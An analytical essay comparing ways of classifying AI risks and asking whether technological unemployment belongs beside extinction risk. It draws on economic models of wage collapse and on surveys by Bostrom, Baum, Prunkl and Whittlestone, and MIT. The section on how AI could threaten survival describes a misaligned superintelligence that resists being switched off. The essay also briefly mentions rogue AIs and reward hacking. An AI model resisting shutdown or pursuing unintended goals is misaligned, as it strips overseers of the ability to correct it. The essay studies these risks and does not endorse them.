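# Sorting AI Risks by Time and Type, and Whether Job Loss Belongs with Existential Risk

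## What technological unemployment and existential risk mean

Lists of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often include both job loss and human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for instance, surveys risks ranging from dangerous capabilities to existential threats, including the displacement of workers and wages too low to live on. Researchers, governments and journalists sort such lists by expected date, cause or severity. However the lists are sorted, these two risks are hard to weigh against each other. Economists can study two centuries of wages and employment, but there are no past human extinctions to study, so the case for taking extinction seriously rests far more on argument than on data.

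Each term also covers several outcomes. "Job loss" can mean a closed factory or the end of paid work, and "existential risk" includes some futures in which nobody dies.

### Technological unemployment

The classic definition of technological unemployment, from the economist John Maynard Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), is unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. Keynes called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would rise to between four and eight times their 1930 level within a century. Writers on AI, by contrast, usually mean a lasting loss of paid work because machines do it better or more cheaply. Whether the loss would last depends largely on how much human work the machines can take over.

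In partial displacement, machines take over some jobs or tasks while workers can still find other paid work. Past displacement has been of this kind. Machines replaced muscle in the nineteenth century, computers later replaced routine information processing, and workers moved to tasks that machines could not yet do. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, cite an estimate that 63.5% of US employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940.

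Full substitution means that machines can do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people. Displaced workers can then no longer rely on new kinds of jobs, because machines can do those too. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a technology that can substitute for human workers in every task, including tasks that nobody has invented yet.

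Much of the dispute over whether job loss belongs beside extinction depends on whether a speaker means partial displacement or full substitution. An economist who points out that automation has so far created at least as much work as it destroyed is talking about partial displacement. That record is a good reason for calm about partial displacement but a much weaker one for calm about full substitution, because it came from workers moving to tasks that machines couldn't do, which would no longer happen.

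The shift from partial displacement to full substitution need not be smooth. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) counts a job as fully automated only when machines can do every one of its core tasks. If, for illustration, each job had ten core tasks and machines could do 90% of all tasks, spread at random across jobs, the chance that they could do all ten tasks of a given job would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. Roughly 65% of jobs would still need a person. If machines could do 99% of tasks, only about 10% of jobs would. Automatable tasks are not spread at random in reality, but the arithmetic suggests that employment could look healthy until quite late in the process.

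What AI can do also differs from what firms use it to do. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) separates the share of tasks that AGI could in principle perform from the share that firms actually hand over after accounting for cost, profit and friction, and the gap can be wide. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) models firms that choose between human labour, partial automation and full automation for each task. Partial automation is often cheapest even where full automation is technically feasible, and complex tasks retain more human labour than simple ones. But that result reflects the costs of current technology, which change. In an example from Korinek and Juelfs, the machinery to replace one worker in the job most expensive to automate costs $1 billion, a worker's subsistence costs $1,000, and machine costs halve every two years. After about 40 years, the machinery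 costs less than the worker's subsistence.

Losing a job, earning less and losing any way to earn a living are also separate harms. A displaced worker who soon finds similar work suffers only the first. Pay can also fall for people who never lose a job. Korinek and Juelfs report that real wages have stagnated or declined for large groups of less-educated US workers in recent decades, and they cite research that attributes most of the decline to automation. In the gravest case they describe, which they call the economic redundancy of labour, machines do the work for less than it costs to keep a person alive, so people can no longer survive on a market wage.

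Barnett uses a textbook equation to show how wages could fall that far. Output is *Y* = *A L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ, where *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, *a A L*ᵃ⁻¹ *K*ᵇ. Because *a* is below 1, the wage falls as *L* grows, and AI systems that can fully replace workers add to *L*. If *a* is 0.6 (an illustrative value) and the effective workforce grows tenfold while capital and technology stay fixed, the wage drops by about 60%. Barnett calls this simple version potentially misleading, because AI would also help to build capital and speed up invention. He thinks wages could hold up or rise for many years before scarce land and energy pull them down.

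None of this requires a world without jobs. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy where someone must press the machines' on-switch every morning, so human labour is still essential, but any additional worker produces less than the cost of staying alive. Barnett points out that a person willing to work for any wage, even zero, can always find a job. By contrast, *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* describes a case where most human-filled jobs disappear and total labour income collapses, while average pay in the few remaining jobs holds steady or rises. A low unemployment rate or a high average wage could therefore hide the end of work as a livelihood.

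People can also live without wages. In Korinek and Juelfs's model, a person survives as long as wages and other income, such as dividends or benefits, together cover subsistence. Barnett makes the same point and says he is not predicting starvation. Full substitution could bring mass destitution or something like Keynes's age of leisure, depending on who owns the machines and how governments distribute what the machines produce.

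### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but the definition also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of their potential.

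Bostrom set existential risks apart with a grid that sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. He classed global recessions, "even major ones", as endurable, though he added that endurable does not mean acceptable. He also classed a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style Reich as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover from either.

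*A New Typology of Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), uses ageing to illustrate a flaw in the 2002 grid. Ageing counts as global and terminal because it kills every member of every generation, but the population itself does not grow old and die. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) offers an improved scheme that accounts for this difference. *Risk Decomposition*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook from the French centre CeSIA, describes this finer grid. Scope runs from personal through local and global to trans-generational (numerous generations) and pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations). Severity runs from imperceptible to endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. Existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing.

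Four scenarios from the AI debate fall on this grid as follows.

| Scenario | Scope | Severity | Existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local factory closes | Local | Endurable | No |
| Unemployment stands at 20% worldwide for a decade | Global | Endurable | No |
| A few owners of AI rule permanently | Pan-generational | Crushing, if they suppress or waste most of humanity's potential | Probably |
| Humanity goes extinct | Pan-generational | Crushing | Yes |

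The closure may well crush a particular worker who never recovers from it, but the grid's ratings apply to the whole affected group. Ten years of 20% unemployment worldwide would be temporary, even though it would ruin and shorten a great many lives.

Permanent rule by a few owners is hard to classify. Bostrom's 2002 paper includes a version of it in which a small group controls the first superintelligence, selects its goals and leaves a world that reflects only the group's own values. His judgment of that outcome depended on what those values were. If the owners kept everyone else healthy and comfortable, the outcome would look mild in terms of quality of life but could still be a catastrophe in terms of lost potential. Full substitution is hard to classify for a similar reason. Its scope would be wide and perhaps lasting, but its severity could be anything from imperceptible to crushing,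 depending on how people without wages got their income.

CeSIA adopts a different definition, under which an existential risk could eliminate humanity, or kill large parts of it and leave the survivors unable to rebuild present living standards. Read literally, this excludes permanent rule by AI owners, which need not kill anyone, although the same chapter gives a permanent global dictatorship as an example of existential risk. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the competing definitions, which differ, among other things, on whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value, and on whether to judge it by prospects beforehand or by how history turns out. The choice of definition makes little difference for extinction, but it may decide whether a future in which humanity is comfortable but powerless counts as an existential catastrophe.

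A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe worldwide damage from which recovery may be possible. CeSIA mentions a rough threshold, a threat to the survival of at least 10% of the world's population, and says the Black Death may have reached it. A decade of mass unemployment would not meet that threshold unless it also caused deaths on an enormous scale, though it might qualify under a looser reading of "severe". A risk factor, a term the philosopher Toby Ord uses in *The Precipice* (2020), is something that is not itself an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely. The usual example is war between great powers, which humanity could survive but which would raise the danger from nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics. Mass unemployment might also be survivable and still make extinction more likely, for instance by weakening people's hold on power.

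### How an AI system could threaten human survival

The argument that AI is an extinction risk starts from superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive domains, including strategy, science and engineering. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, considers it likely to follow swiftly once machines match human reasoning. The worry is that such a system might pursue aims its developers did not intend, a fault known as misalignment. In Bostrom's 2002 illustration, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A machine could do this without hating anyone if its goal took no account of human life. People could not simply switch it off, because a system that can out-plan them could foresee the attempt and would have reason to prevent it, since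 being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal. Researchers use the term loss of control for the condition in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Bostrom was describing programmers who write down the wrong goal. Developers today mostly train their systems instead, and CeSIA traces misalignment to problems in the training process as well as in design. The argument requires that superintelligence is possible, that its aims go wrong without anyone catching the error in time, and that its intellect gives it power over the physical world. A sceptic can question each of these, and Bostrom's illustration assumes the last without arguing for it.

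### What a sorting scheme is for

Bostrom drew his grid to work out where effort should go. He argued that societies learned to handle accidents, wars and epidemics by trial and error, which fails for a catastrophe that allows no second attempt. Someone who sets research priorities on this reasoning will sort risks by severity and put irrecoverable ones first, even when they look improbable.

Assigning responsibility requires sorting risks differently, by cause. CeSIA sorts first by cause because it holds that people must categorise risks before they can set up defences, and a malicious user requires different defences from a faulty training process. Unemployment is hard to sort this way because no single firm that automates a department has caused a worldwide shortage of paid work, and each may have acted sensibly.

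Regulators need legal categories they can check, and courts need ones they can apply. "Permanently curtails humanity's potential" is a poor test for both purposes, whereas a legislator can define a mass layoff by the number of dismissals. The public mostly wants to know what is coming and how soon. A worker choosing a trade and a parent thinking about a child's old age need different warnings, and labels based on time are the most directly relevant to them.

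## Sorting AI risks by near, medium and long term

When AI researchers began to argue about "near-term" and "long-term" issues, they mostly used the words for two groups of colleagues who disagreed about what deserved attention, rather than for dates. People can therefore agree about when a risk will arrive and still label it differently, as they do with job loss.

### How the labels arose

The long-term label was in use before the dispute became prominent. In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, ran a panel on "Long-Term AI Futures". According to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and its Impact* (2018), the panel considered the socioeconomic, ethical and legal issues that AI raises, and reactions to the panel led the society's president, Eric Horvitz, to design a study that would reassess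 AI about every five years for at least a century. "Long-term" here meant looking far ahead at any subject.

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2018) calls people who want attention given to radically transformative future AI "futurists", and people who want it given to existing and imminent AI "presentists". He traces the futurist side to the field's early days, when researchers predicted that machines would soon think at a human level, and the presentist side to the slump that followed when those predictions failed and most researchers turned to narrower systems. Two developments in the mid-2010s made the divide more prominent. Deep learning, a method of training large neural networks, improved so quickly that applications from medical diagnosis to self-driving cars began to appear, which also made bolder predictions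 more plausible. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and warnings from celebrities drew wide attention to those predictions.

Presentists often treated the futurists' concerns as a waste of time. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2016 that worrying about machines smarter than humans was a distraction from discrimination by algorithms already in use. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher, compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, suggested that AI that nobody would build within 25 years was not worth attention. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that it could be.

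Baum's near-term issues are discrimination, military uses, the safety of self-driving cars and medical systems, and disruption of labour markets, which he calls "technological unemployment". He does not say whether he means partial displacement of workers or full substitution, though the rest of the list suggests partial displacement. His long-term issues are superintelligence and the emulation of human brains in software.

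Dates had little to do with why people joined either camp. Baum writes that some futurists wanted to build a machine with general intelligence. Others reasoned that if all lives count equally, and far more people may live in the future than live now, then anything that could change the whole course of the future deserves attention, even if it is improbable and centuries away. Someone who reasons this way would care just as much about a superintelligence due next year. Presentist researchers distrusted claims that nobody could test, and some feared for the field's respectability. These objections would apply equally to a speculative claim about next year.

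### The neglected middle

Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, saw the same two clusters and a wide gap between them, which they thought arose because researchers tend to approach AI through their existing interests and training. In a follow-up paper, Parson (2020) adds that researchers can observe immediate harms, and for superintelligence they can assume what the machine is able to do and deduce the consequences. Neither method works well in the middle, where the outcome depends on how firms, governments and voters use the technology.

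Their main criterion for the middle range is scale. Today's systems mostly slot into decisions that existing actors already make, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a court's ruling. AI enters the medium term, on their account, when it does one of the following:

- It performs a familiar function at such scale that the effects change in kind, for instance by stripping the current decision-makers of power.
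- It takes deliberate control of outcomes that now emerge from markets or social norms without anyone choosing them.
- It does something that no person or institution does at present.

Parson and colleagues define the medium term as the period when people still largely develop and deploy AI. It ends when AI starts to direct itself, and they attach no date to that point. They include in this period AI that coordinates economic activity on a larger scale than any company, AI that takes over parts of legislating or judging, and new tools for manipulating people.

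Parson and colleagues describe the displacement of livelihoods as an immediate concern that grows as AI applications expand. They treat job loss as one mechanism, already operating, that greater scale and speed could transform, rather than as two separate risks. This fits the move from partial displacement to full substitution reasonably well, up to the point where displaced workers have no other paid work to go to.

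Baum returned to the gap in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020). According to a summary by his employer, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), the paper lists six things that people can mean when they sort AI by term: calendar years, feasibility, certainty, capability, the size of the impacts, and urgency. People who discuss near-term AI tend to stress feasibility and certainty, while people who discuss long-term AI stress capability and impact. Baum does the same, defining near-term AI as systems that exist or that developers have a clear path to building, long-term AI as systems with at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI as whatever lies between.

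Baum defines near-term and long-term AI by different criteria, so the categories can overlap in time, as he acknowledges. The US Air Force plans to fly the B-52H bomber, built in the 1960s, into the 2050s. If it installed today's AI in the aircraft and never replaced it, that AI would still count as near-term decades from now. Human-level AI, which counts as long-term, could arrive before then.

Baum was interested in the medium term partly as a way to reconcile presentists and futurists. His "medium-term AI hypothesis" is that there is an intermediate period that matters by both camps' standards, because its technology is feasible enough for presentists and consequential enough for futurists. He concedes that the period could instead be too uncertain for presentists and too minor for futurists. He applied the hypothesis to four domains. He found fairly good support for it in governance institutions,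 since an agency founded now may still exist when much more capable AI arrives, and in the armed forces and security agencies, some of which already pay attention to long-term AI. He found it unclear whether international or industry-wide cooperation would last long enough, and whether companies would have a financial reason to develop the precursors of human-level AI.

Employment is not among the four domains, although it looks like a good candidate. Partial displacement of workers is familiar enough to interest a presentist, and the stakes would interest a futurist if displacement grew towards full substitution.

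### Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions

By 2020, researchers disagreed about whether job loss was a near-, medium- or long-term concern. Baum had listed it as near-term, and Parson and colleagues had treated it as both immediate and medium-term. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) counted "wide-scale loss of jobs" as a long-term issue, separate from superintelligence.

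Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone's *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) argues that people who say "near-term" or "long-term" treat four separate choices about what to study as one.

**Capabilities** concerns how advanced the technology is. Research can range from the effects of current AI systems, such as the face recognition that police already use, to the effects of much more advanced ones, such as superintelligence.

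**Impacts** concerns when the effects on society occur, from immediately to far in the future. This is easy to confuse with capabilities, and Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that the confusion leads people to neglect the long-run effects of present-day systems. They asked how injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have lasting, irreversible consequences for inequality. They also noted that applications that use large amounts of data are beginning to change privacy norms, and asked what the long-term effects might be.

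**Certainty** is how well people understand an issue. Biased algorithms are relatively well understood because researchers can test them and count the errors. Claims about a superintelligence's goals are far more speculative.

**Extremity** concerns scale. Some researchers take an interest in harms of every size, and others give priority to those that could be exceptionally large.

Each dimension is a spectrum, and Prunkl and Whittlestone don't claim that the four are fully independent. Looking for the largest possible harms usually means accepting more speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that this tension between extremity and certainty may be a central cause of the split between the camps.

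A sceptic could object that capabilities and impacts are harder to separate than the paper suggests. If "long-term" means centuries or longer, as it does for many futurists, it isn't obvious how a biased algorithm in use today could have long-term effects. It could more plausibly lead to inequality that persists for two or three generations, which most people would call long-lasting. The objection weakens the paper's examples, but it also gives some support to the paper's complaint, because two people could accept the same forecast about inequality and still disagree over whether to call it long-term.

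The four choices reflect deeper disagreements. Some are moral, such as whether people alive today have a special claim on us, or whether the worst-off should come first. A researcher who gives priority to the worst-off may well work on fairness whatever she thinks about speculation. Other disagreements are factual, such as how fast AI will improve and whether anyone can usefully influence events far in the future. Someone who expects very fast progress will think preparing for advanced AI is much more urgent than someone who expects decades of slow improvement.

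Prunkl and Whittlestone make modest proposals for clearer communication. They want researchers who use terms like "near-term" to specify which sense they intend, and at least to distinguish immediate from distant impacts and current from advanced capabilities. They also want researchers to state the assumptions behind their priorities. They praise Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for stating that it focuses on extreme risks from advanced AI, though they wanted more of the reasoning, and they praise Parson and colleagues for explaining why they chose the middle range. Researchers should also try to understand why other people's priorities differ, and conferences and journals could create opportunities for this. A researcher following this advice might write that she is studying partial job displacement by current systems over the next five years, a fairly certain harm of limited scale, rather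 than calling job loss a near-term risk.

### Four AI risks on the four dimensions

The dimensions are easiest to judge by using them. The scores below are illustrative, and Prunkl and Whittlestone did not assign them.

| Issue | Capabilities needed | Timing of impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lending model that is biased against some applicants | Current | Immediate, with some effects lasting decades | High | Low to moderate |
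| Displacement of truck drivers (partial displacement) | Current or somewhat better | Years to a few decades | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Full substitution of human labour | Far beyond current | Could last for generations | Low | High, depending on how people get an income |
| Loss of control | Far beyond current | Could be permanent | Low | Very high, up to extinction |

The two kinds of unemployment get different scores. Displacement of truck drivers scores much like the biased lending model because it needs no great advance in AI, resembles earlier episodes of automation, and harms a limited group, however badly. Full substitution scores like loss of control on capabilities and certainty because it more or less requires AGI as Barnett defines it and has no precedent. A single row for "technological unemployment" would have to cover the full range of scores in each column.

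The two bottom rows still differ on extremity. Loss of control to a system with hostile or indifferent aims could kill everyone, while a reader who expects governments to share out the proceeds of full substitution could fairly lower its rating to moderate. The certainty column is also open to challenge. An economist might rate full substitution as less speculative than loss of control, because firms have an obvious reason to replace workers with cheaper machines, whereas loss of control requires a fault that developers are trying to prevent.

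Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argue that it is a mistake to see near-term and long-term concerns as disconnected. They say people worried about distant risks should follow present-day work, because the research directions, policies and collaborations that take hold now could significantly affect what happens later. People worried about present harms could learn from the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. For example, a union negotiating over self-driving trucks has reason to ask what happens to its members if the next system can also do the jobs they would retrain for.

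Sorting issues separately by time can also miss their combined effects. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* warns that algorithmic bias, rising technological unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in far more extreme global inequality than exists today. None of these issues needs human-level AI to begin, yet the resulting inequality could be very hard to undo.

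### When forecasts change

Labels that refer to actual dates are also flawed because an issue changes category when forecasts shorten, even though nothing about the issue has changed.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician whose sympathies lie mostly with AI safety, proposes dropping the time labels in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). He thinks it invites confusion to call the arrival of AI powerful enough to decide humanity's future "long-term" when many leading experts expect it within the decade. He notes that in 2020 and 2021, forecasts typically put it decades away. The most ambitious analysis of the period, by Ajeya Cotra, gave a median of about thirty years, with a very wide spread. By 2024, estimates were often under ten years.

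Under Etzioni's 25-year limit, a new forecast can abruptly change whether a risk deserves attention. Cotra's median fell outside the limit, and a forecast of eight years falls well inside it. The way such a system might escape control and the number of people it could kill are the same in both cases.

The passage of time has a similar effect. In *How can we deal with AI risks?*, written in November 2023, Jovan Kurbalija sorts risks into short-, mid- and long-term. Job loss is short-term, domination by a few AI companies is mid-term and could arrive in 5 to 10 years, and extinction is long-term. By late 2028, five years after he wrote, domination by a few companies would have to be reclassified as short-term, even if nobody had learned anything new about it.

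If forecasts shortened and people came to expect machines to replace human labor entirely within ten years, that would become a near-term employment issue alongside the displacement of truck drivers, though the two problems differ. Officials might then turn to retraining schemes, which suit workers who can move to other jobs but do little for people whose next job a machine can also do.

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest borrowing a matrix from corporate risk management that plots each risk by likelihood and impact. They tentatively place runaway AI that causes extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. Likelihood and impact correspond roughly to certainty and extremity. The matrix has no time axis, but each likelihood still depends on the period it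 covers. A forecaster who starts to expect advanced AI sooner will raise her estimate of the chance that people lose control of AI by 2030, even if her estimate of the chance that they ever do stays the same.

### What the labels are good for

The time labels have survived these criticisms partly because they are simple. A newspaper reader can grasp "short-term" and "long-term" immediately, whereas Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme requires four judgements about every issue. But "near-term" can also imply that people who worry about discrimination are short-sighted, and "long-term" can make those who worry about superintelligence seem far-sighted.

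Planners also need dates. A city that expects a flood in five years has to prepare differently from one that expects the same flood in fifty. On this view, when forecasts shorten and a risk moves to a nearer category, the move reflects a real change for whoever must prepare for it. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, adds that short-term and long-term AI risks call for different people, because different institutions are best placed to handle them. These are good reasons to date risks, but much weaker reasons to treat the date as a measure of how severe or speculative a risk is.

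The most interesting defence applies to the medium term and draws on a problem named after the technology scholar David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life its effects are hard to predict, but by the time they are clear, companies and users depend on it and resist change. Parson and colleagues describe this as a real tension, though not an absolute one. In response, the Cambridge essay proposes that researchers study what current trends in AI could bring about over the next 5 to 15 years, which may be a "sweet spot" where the effects are close enough to study but not yet entrenched. For employment, that would mean examining which occupations could shrink together, before firms have reorganised around AI and displaced workers have lost their bargaining power. This approach works only if AI changes slowly enough for 15-year projections to be useful, and anyone who shares Häggström's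 view of timelines will doubt that it does.

The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch still sorts AI risks by time horizon. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) distinguishes current, short-term, mid-term and long-term risks. The group takes all of them seriously and rejects AGI as the sole focus, because it thinks outsized attention to AGI and superintelligence undermines the regulation of highly capable models that already exist. Its own work concentrates on the present and the near future. It uses the horizons to explain how it spends its effort, which is more careful than using them to rank risks by importance.

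*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives time a smaller role. It divides the debate into "transformationalists", who think that continued AI development will inevitably have a profound effect on society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Time comes up in one of the three questions the paper examines, which is how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict. The other two are whether non-biological intelligence is possible and what course technological development will take. Skeptics might leave full substitution off the list, and would not move it from the near-term column to the long-term one, because classifying a risk as long-term partly concedes that it is coming.

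## Sorting AI risks by cause, severity and legal category

When researchers sort AI risks by cause, each risk stays in the same category even if forecasts change. If they halve their estimate of the time until superintelligence arrives, an AI system that escapes its developers' control is still a technical failure, and a shortage of paid work is still a result of how employers use the technology. Several recent surveys of AI risk sort mainly by cause for this reason or similar ones, while lawmakers tend to sort by kinds of harm that a regulator can check. Most of the surveys broadly agree that job loss is a side effect of AI spreading through the economy. Extinction is harder to place because it is an outcome that could have several quite different causes.

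### The MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) classifies AI risks drawn from existing classifications. The team, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), searched academic databases for published lists of AI risks and kept those that met criteria set in advance. It then asked their authors what else to include and followed up the references. This produced 43 documents, and the team copied each risk into a database with a quotation and page number. By March 2025 the database held 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

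The team started with the existing scheme that seemed to fit best, tried to place every risk in it, and changed the categories wherever a risk didn't fit. It repeated this until the scheme covered the whole database. The team ended up with two taxonomies because some documents listed broad causes, such as people creating dangerous AI by mistake, while others listed narrower hazards, such as poor training data, and it found no sensible way to merge them.

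The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The sources attribute 41% of risks to AI systems and 39% to humans, with the rest unclear. They place 62% of risks after deployment and 13% before.

The researchers coded each risk as its source presented it, so job loss has no fixed position in this taxonomy. They would probably code it as human and intentional if the source describes companies dismissing staff to save money, but could code it as AI and unintentional if the source describes AI pushing workers out of their jobs. The second code is also plausible for a system that slips out of its developers' control. The source's wording could therefore determine whether the two risks share a category, which makes this taxonomy a poor guide to whether they belong together.

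The domain taxonomy is more useful for that purpose. It sorts risks into seven domains (discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harms, and AI system safety) and 24 subdomains. Job loss falls in the sixth domain, mainly under "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", which 41% of the documents cover. A neighbouring subdomain, on AI devaluing human effort such as art and coding, is covered by 35%. The seventh domain includes AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, which 48% cover.

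No subdomain is devoted to extinction. A warning about extinction would be classified by its mechanism, so an engineered pandemic would fall under weapons and mass harm in the fourth domain, and a hostile superintelligence under the seventh.

The 41% and 48% figures cover too much to show whether people who list AI risks give job loss and loss of control similar attention. A document that discusses inequality but never mentions layoffs counts towards the 41%. The 48% includes documents about reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in how its trainers score it, and most reward hacking is nowhere near an existential threat. The figures also don't show how many documents cover both risks. The overlap could be anywhere from none to 41%, and would be about 20% if covering one risk had no bearing on covering the other.

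The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced Version 4 in December 2025, with nine more documents and a total of over 1,700 risks. It includes no new percentages, so those above describe the 65 documents in Version 3. The new documents include a framework by Chin that covers only six catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. Job loss isn't one of them, though it appears in many of the broader lists.

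### Misuse, misalignment and systemic risk

*The AI Risk Spectrum* sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible. People who deliberately use AI to do harm are responsible for misuse, and the AI system itself is responsible for misalignment. Systemic risk covers harm that arises from how AI spreads through society, without any one actor intending it. The paper counts mass unemployment as a systemic risk, alongside concentration of power, the erosion of shared knowledge, human dependence on AI, and the permanent locking-in of today's values. It classes all five as "accumulative" risks, meaning they build up over time.

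Full substitution fits reasonably well here, since nobody decides to abolish paid work. Partial displacement fits less well, because a manager who replaces a call centre with a chatbot knows exactly who will lose their jobs, and may have chosen the software to cut those jobs.

The paper separately sorts risks by severity into individual or local, catastrophic and existential risks. It gives mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies as an example of a catastrophic risk. Its existential risks include extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

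Unemployment qualifies as catastrophic partly because the paper sets the threshold at about 10% of the world's population being *affected*. This puts a deep global jobs crisis in the same class as the Black Death. The CeSIA textbook chapter mentioned a threat to the *survival* of 10%, a threshold that unemployment would rarely meet.

The paper also describes a loss that doesn't fit neatly into any of the three levels. "Ikigai risks", from a Japanese word for purpose in life, are futures in which people are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose because AI does every meaningful activity better than they do. Full substitution with generous public support could have this result. Whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on how much of a good life comes from being useful to other people, which economists can't determine by measuring incomes.

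The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides risks in a similar way, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Governments commissioned the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. "Malfunctions" is broader than misalignment because it includes ordinary unreliability, such as inventing facts or writing faulty code. It also includes loss of control, so the category groups the gravest failure the report considers with everyday errors. Systemic risks include labour market impacts and threats to human autonomy, such as weakened critical thinking.

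The report treats evidence and severity as separate matters. Carina Prunkl, whose four dimensions also separate certainty from extremity, was one of its two lead writers. The report finds no effect so far on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. In February 2026, it judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. For risks that depend on future capabilities, it relies more on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

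The 2026 edition also narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, but kept labour market impacts. Job loss had appeared beside discrimination on the presentists' list that Baum described. The 2026 edition separates the two and places job loss with loss of control among the risks that could grow as AI improves.

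### Competition as a source of catastrophe

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, looks for the sources of catastrophe and names four of them:

- **Malicious use**, such as terrorists engineering a pandemic.
- **The AI race**, in which competition pushes companies and governments to deploy AI too quickly.
- **Organizational risks**, such as accidents and leaks at companies that neglect safety.
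- **Rogue AIs**, meaning systems that people can no longer control.

The Center lists mass unemployment under the AI race. In its account, companies automate more and more kinds of labour because it is profitable, until AI systems run much of the economy. People then depend on those systems for their basic needs and lose the skills to do without them. The Center calls this condition enfeeblement and describes it as a way of ceding control of civilisation to AI.

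Extinction appears under the same heading, in the discussion of military competition. The Center argues that countries may risk extinction to avoid certain defeat, as it believes both sides did in the Cold War. Extinction through loss of control, the more familiar route, comes under rogue AIs. The AI race is therefore the only category in this scheme that explicitly includes both mass unemployment and a path to extinction. In both cases, competitors make choices that are sensible individually but leave everyone worse off.

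Competition explains job loss less well than it explains the development of dangerous weapons. A company with no rivals would still replace workers with cheaper machines to raise its profits, though competition makes automation faster and harder to resist. A government with no rivals would have much less reason to gamble on a dangerous weapon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* instead treats races between developers as an amplifier that makes every kind of risk more likely, which seems a better description of competition's role in unemployment.

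### Amodei's five risks

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, lists economic disruption beside the dangers of AI autonomy and misuse. He asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appears around 2027, and names five things a national security adviser should worry about.

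1. **Autonomy risks.** The country might have hostile aims of its own and be able to dominate the world.
2. **Misuse for destruction.** It might follow instructions from anybody, including terrorists.
3. **Misuse for seizing power.** A dictator or a company might control it and use it to rule everyone else.
4. **Economic disruption.** It might trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment or extreme concentration of wealth.
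5. **Indirect effects.** The changes it brings might come so quickly that they destabilise society.

Amodei puts the five risks on one list but does not treat them as the same sort of problem. He calls the first three security risks, and he discusses the economy on the assumption that those have been put aside or solved. On this account, mass unemployment can happen even when AI does what people want. It may even become more likely then, since employers have more reason to use software that reliably follows instructions. Safety research that improves control of AI systems therefore reduces the danger of extinction in the first category but could hasten job loss in the fourth.

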